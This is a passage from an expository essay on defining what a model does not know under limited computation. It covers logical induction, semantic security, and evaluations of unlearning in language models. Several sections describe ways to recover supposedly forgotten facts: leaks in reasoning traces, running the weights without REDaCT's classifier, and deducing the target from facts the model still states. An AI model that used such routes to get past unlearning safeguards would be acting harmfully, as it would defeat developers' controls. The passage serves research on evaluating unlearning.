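The third repair lets the agent consider *impossible worlds*, in which a mathematical falsehood is true. Halpern and Pucella suggest describing the worlds loosely and discarding only those that fail a simple test. Such a test might show that 3 is prime but could not show whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is. If the agent wonders about k such numbers, it starts with 2^k worlds, all but one of them impossible, and eliminates more as the test gets more resources. The digit of π gives ten worlds, one for each possible answer. An agent that has calculated nothing rules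 out none of them, and one that has finished the calculation knows the answer, so the agent's degree of ignorance depends on how long it has spent calculating.

The repairs differ more once probabilities are added. With awareness, the ordinary laws of probability still hold, so the true digit still has probability 1. With impossible worlds, an agent can give each digit a probability of 10%, but can also give 90% to both a statement and its negation. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only remaining constraint on a statement's probability is that it lie between 0 and 1. Measuring information requires a better reason for choosing one set of probabilities over another.

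### What one computation reveals about another

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, proposed measuring information by the changing predictions of a bounded reasoner. Let P be a predictor with limited time, and let B be a list of results that it already has. To find how informative a computation X is about a computation Y, compare

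P(Y | B) with P(Y | B, X = x),

where x is the actual output of X. The difference could be the drop in entropy, the KL divergence, or the change in the probability of Y's true output. Nothing in the world has to vary, because the uncertainty belongs to the predictor.

In Benson-Tilsen's main example, X and Y are unrelated, difficult computations that each output 0 or 1, and Z is X xor Y. The predictor gives each possible output of X, Y and Z a probability of 0.5. Suppose X and Y both output 1, so Z is 0. If the predictor learns Y, its probabilities for X should not change, but its probability for the true value of Z might rise from 0.5 to about 0.8, a figure he chose for illustration.

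The rise occurs because knowing Y saves time. Z contains the code of both X and Y, so we assume that the predictor gets twice as long to predict it, say two hours instead of one. Spending one hour on X alone doesn't help, and neither does spending an hour on each. If the predictor is given Y, it can spend both hours on X. If X and Y were fair coin tosses, Y would have no mutual information with Z, as in the one-time pad, because the result of a coin toss can't be worked out by thinking longer.

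The time allowed determines the size of the effect. Suppose that up to one hour's work on X or Y yields nothing, two hours yield the right output with probability 0.8, and four hours settle it. If the predictor divides its time equally until it learns Y, and its errors are independent, the results are:

| Hours allowed for Z | Probability of Z's true value | After learning Y | Drop in uncertainty |
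|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 bits |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.90 bits |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The last row illustrates Benson-Tilsen's most important objection. If a predictor is powerful enough to compute an answer, nothing else can give it information about that answer, not even a program that performs exactly the same calculation. The measure relies on the predictor's uncertainty to detect connections, so it fails once the predictor can compute the answer. Limiting the predictor's time does not fully solve the problem. The predictor needs enough time to read B, so the limit must rise as B gets longer, until the predictor can calculate the answer without having learned anything relevant from B.

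Benson-Tilsen adds that the measure depends on the choice of predictor, since two good predictors may use the same result differently. Observation can also supply mathematical information, for example when a computer in the next room displays the output of Y. He had considered using the measure for safety, by giving an agent only results that leave it uncertain about some computation, but he doubts that this would work. He also doubts that the whole proposal would work as stated.

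### Logical induction

The measure needs a standard for good prediction by a reasoner that is not logically omniscient. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues supplied one in *Logical Induction* (2016) by treating a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a probability of 10% corresponds to a price of 10 cents. Each day the reasoner publishes new prices, while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that buys and sells shares in response to the prices. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

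Suppose that a new share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" goes on sale each day, for ever larger n, and that the price stays near 5 cents. If one digit in ten continues to be a 7, a trader who keeps buying gains about 5 cents a share on average, and the total profit grows without limit. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. If a program can efficiently generate a sequence of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, even if the prover will take far longer to reach that theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists.

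This gives Benson-Tilsen's predictor a principled standard, but it does not make his measure usable. The guarantees concern the long run, so they do not determine the probability of a particular digit on a given day. For any fixed digit, the price eventually approaches $0 or $1, and another computation then adds no information. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and does not choose which questions to work on. They write that it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. One version of Benson-Tilsen's measure requires such beliefs, because it averages over every output of X to which the predictor gives a nonzero probability.

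### A ciphertext that determines the message

Cryptographers use a more practical definition of computational ignorance. *Semantic security*, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced in 1982, requires that a ciphertext be useless to any observer with realistic computing power. Let Y be the message, C the ciphertext and k the public key, which anyone may use to encrypt. For every efficient program A that tries to compute some property f(Y) of the message, there must be an efficient program A′ that does almost as well without the ciphertext:

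P(A(k,C) = f(Y)) ≤ P(A′(k) = f(Y)) + a negligible amount.

The property f can be the whole message or a single detail of it, such as whether a diagnosis is positive. The definition therefore covers partial information and educated guesses.

Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The receiver multiplies two secret primes to get n, and publishes n with a number x that is not a square modulo either prime. For each bit, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with n, then divides r² by n to send 0, or xr² by n to send 1, and transmits the remainder. If n is 15 and x is 2, an encryption of 0 is always 1 or 4, and an encryption of 1 is always 2 or 8. Anyone can list these values for 15, but if n has 600 digits, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two groups apart without the primes.

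The public key and the ciphertext always determine the encrypted bit, so in standard epistemic logic an observer who has both knows the bit. If the bit is a fair coin toss, the ciphertext gives anyone who has the key the full 1 bit of information about it. Mutual information is therefore too high for an observer who cannot decrypt the bit, whereas it is too low, at zero, for a model that prints the digit of π. Usable information gives the right result for the ciphertext when the predictors are limited to efficient programs, and Brimhall and colleagues' unlearning game limits its adversary in the same way.

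The random r is essential because if each message had only one possible ciphertext, an observer could encrypt "positive" and "negative" with the public key and see which result matched the ciphertext that was sent. Halpern and Pucella discuss a simpler model of an eavesdropper, by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, that misses such attacks. The eavesdropper's knowledge algorithm can split messages and decrypt them with keys it has, but cannot crack anything else. The model is convenient for checking the logic of a protocol, but it treats an eavesdropper who could guess a message correctly nine times in ten as not having the message.

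Semantic security also depends on assumptions that nobody has proved. A large quantum computer could factor n and read every old ciphertext. If a model's weights contained a fact only in encrypted form, observers might be unable to learn it from those weights today but able to do so later. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the fact would have been present all along.

### Facts that other facts entail

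Unlearning usually concerns facts that an observer can deduce quickly. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that must forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model still states that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, a user can work out the rest. Let F be the facts that the model knew, U the facts that it lost, and R a set of rules for deduction. The model has *deeply unlearned* a fact if it does not belong to

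Ω(F∖U, R),

the set of everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules.

A developer wants to remove as little as possible. A *minimal* set of deletions blocks every deduction of the target, and no smaller part of the set does. The facts left over form a remainder, in the terminology of belief revision. There may again be several choices. Here the developer could delete the target along with either the fact naming Wyatt's father or the one naming Camila's husband. Wu and colleagues define *recall* as the share of a minimal set that the model has lost, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. *Accuracy* is the share of all other facts that the model still knows.

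They built a dataset of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules such as the one used to deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child. They fine-tuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage. Deep unlearning was much harder, since a single target could require more than ten deletions. No method averaged at least 80% on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, but at 80% recall, the model's accuracy on the other facts was only 77%.

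Even 80% recall would not have been enough, because the target still follows from the remaining facts whenever recall is below 100%. A method that blocks every deduction must delete all the facts in at least one minimal set, which makes recall 100%. Recall measures progress towards deep unlearning, but an observer needs only one remaining deduction to work out the target.

The definition also has the opposite weakness, because it ignores evidence that falls short of proof. In real families, Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, so the facts about Xavier would make the answer probable without proving it. Children in the dataset take their father's surname, so a shared surname is evidence of kinship even when no rule applies. Deep unlearning ensures only that the remaining facts do not prove the target, which is a much weaker condition than requiring that they give no information about it.

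Deep unlearning also sets no limit on the length of a deduction. This hardly matters for a few hundred family relationships, because a computer can apply all 48 rules quickly, but it would be a serious problem in mathematics. The digits of π follow from its definition and the rules of arithmetic, so a model could deeply unlearn the 87,653rd digit only by forgetting some of the mathematics needed to calculate it.

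### Questions and reasoning that use a forgotten fact

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested indirect questions in the other direction, asking models for conclusions that depend on a forgotten fact. For example, a model that has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a French citizen is asked on which continent he held citizenship, in a question that doesn't mention France. Their benchmark uses six logical forms, and they tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

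Their score, *forget quality*, is the percentage fall in accuracy relative to the original model. A negative score means that accuracy rose. Some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Direct question | Chain of two facts | Eliminating alternatives | Reasoning back from a false consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
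| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |
| Attention shifting | 5.8 | −16.3 | 71.0 | −43.9 |

The task vector method trains a model further on the unwanted facts and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the unwanted text. Gradient ascent looks best on direct questions but worst on elimination, so a test with only one form of question can give a misleading ranking of the methods.

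A correct indirect answer does not always show that the model still knows the fact it was meant to forget. Although "France" implies "Europe", a model could answer "Europe" without knowing "France", because a French-sounding name might be enough to suggest the continent. Forget quality compares accuracy with that of the original model, not with that of guessing, so a model reduced to guesswork could still score well below 100.

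Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can reveal a fact before they reach the answer. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model that was supposed to forget the invented author Kalkidan Abera but named one of her books in its reasoning. An earlier remedy, R²MU, disrupted the model's internal activations during such reasoning. The reasoning then broke down in 95% to 100% of prompts about forgotten authors, usually into repetition that never reached an answer.

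REDaCT checks the model's reasoning sentence by sentence with a classifier, without changing the weights. When the classifier detects a fact the model is meant to forget, the system discards everything from that sentence onwards, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and checks the new text. Maccoby and Wang report perfect forgetting in the answers and near-perfect forgetting in the reasoning, with no breakdowns. However, the method only hides the facts, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifier. Even with the classifier in place, a user could work out a hidden fact from innocent-looking premises that the model can still state.

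Neither experiment shows that a model rederived an answer that unlearning had removed. The original models had learned the facts, so a correct answer may come from a trace left in the weights rather than from deduction. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could train a control model on the facts about Xavier but never on the fact that Wyatt is Camila's child. If the control gives that answer as often as the unlearned model after the same amount of reasoning, deduction is enough to explain the result. If the unlearned model needs fewer steps, it probably retains a trace of the fact.

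### Specifying the computing time

When an answer can be worked out, a definition of not knowing it must state how much computation the observer may use. Let s(t) be the highest chance of success that any permitted observer can achieve in t steps with the model, and s₀(t) the highest chance without it. A workable requirement is

s(t) − s₀(t) ≤ δ for every t up to a limit T,

where δ is the advantage that the developer will tolerate. Both observers start with the same background knowledge, including any premises and rules.

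The condition has to hold at every time up to the limit. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 hours to calculate from scratch, but only 10 with an intermediate result that the model contains. The model gives an observer no advantage in a one-hour test, which is too short even with the model, or in a 2,000-hour test, which is long enough without it. At 100 hours the advantage is large, and a developer who worries about how soon someone obtains the answer should count it.

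Even this requirement fails for a single digit of π. Of the ten programs that each just print one digit, one is right immediately. Its existence makes s₀(t) equal to 1, even if nobody knows which program it is. Cryptographers avoid this problem by drawing the key at random, so that no fixed program can contain the answer in advance. A tester could likewise ask for the nth digit of π, with n drawn at random from a range too large for any permitted observer to have stored all its digits. The digit is still a function of n, but an observer without enough time to compute it should be right only about one time in ten. If the developer cares about one particular result, the tester must instead name the programs that observers might realistically use.

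The time limit must cover the model's own reasoning, the observer's later work and any tools available to either. A language model that cannot give the 87,653rd digit of π directly can write a short program that finds it in under a second on a laptop. Anyone able to run that program can learn the digit, no matter what the developer removes from the weights.
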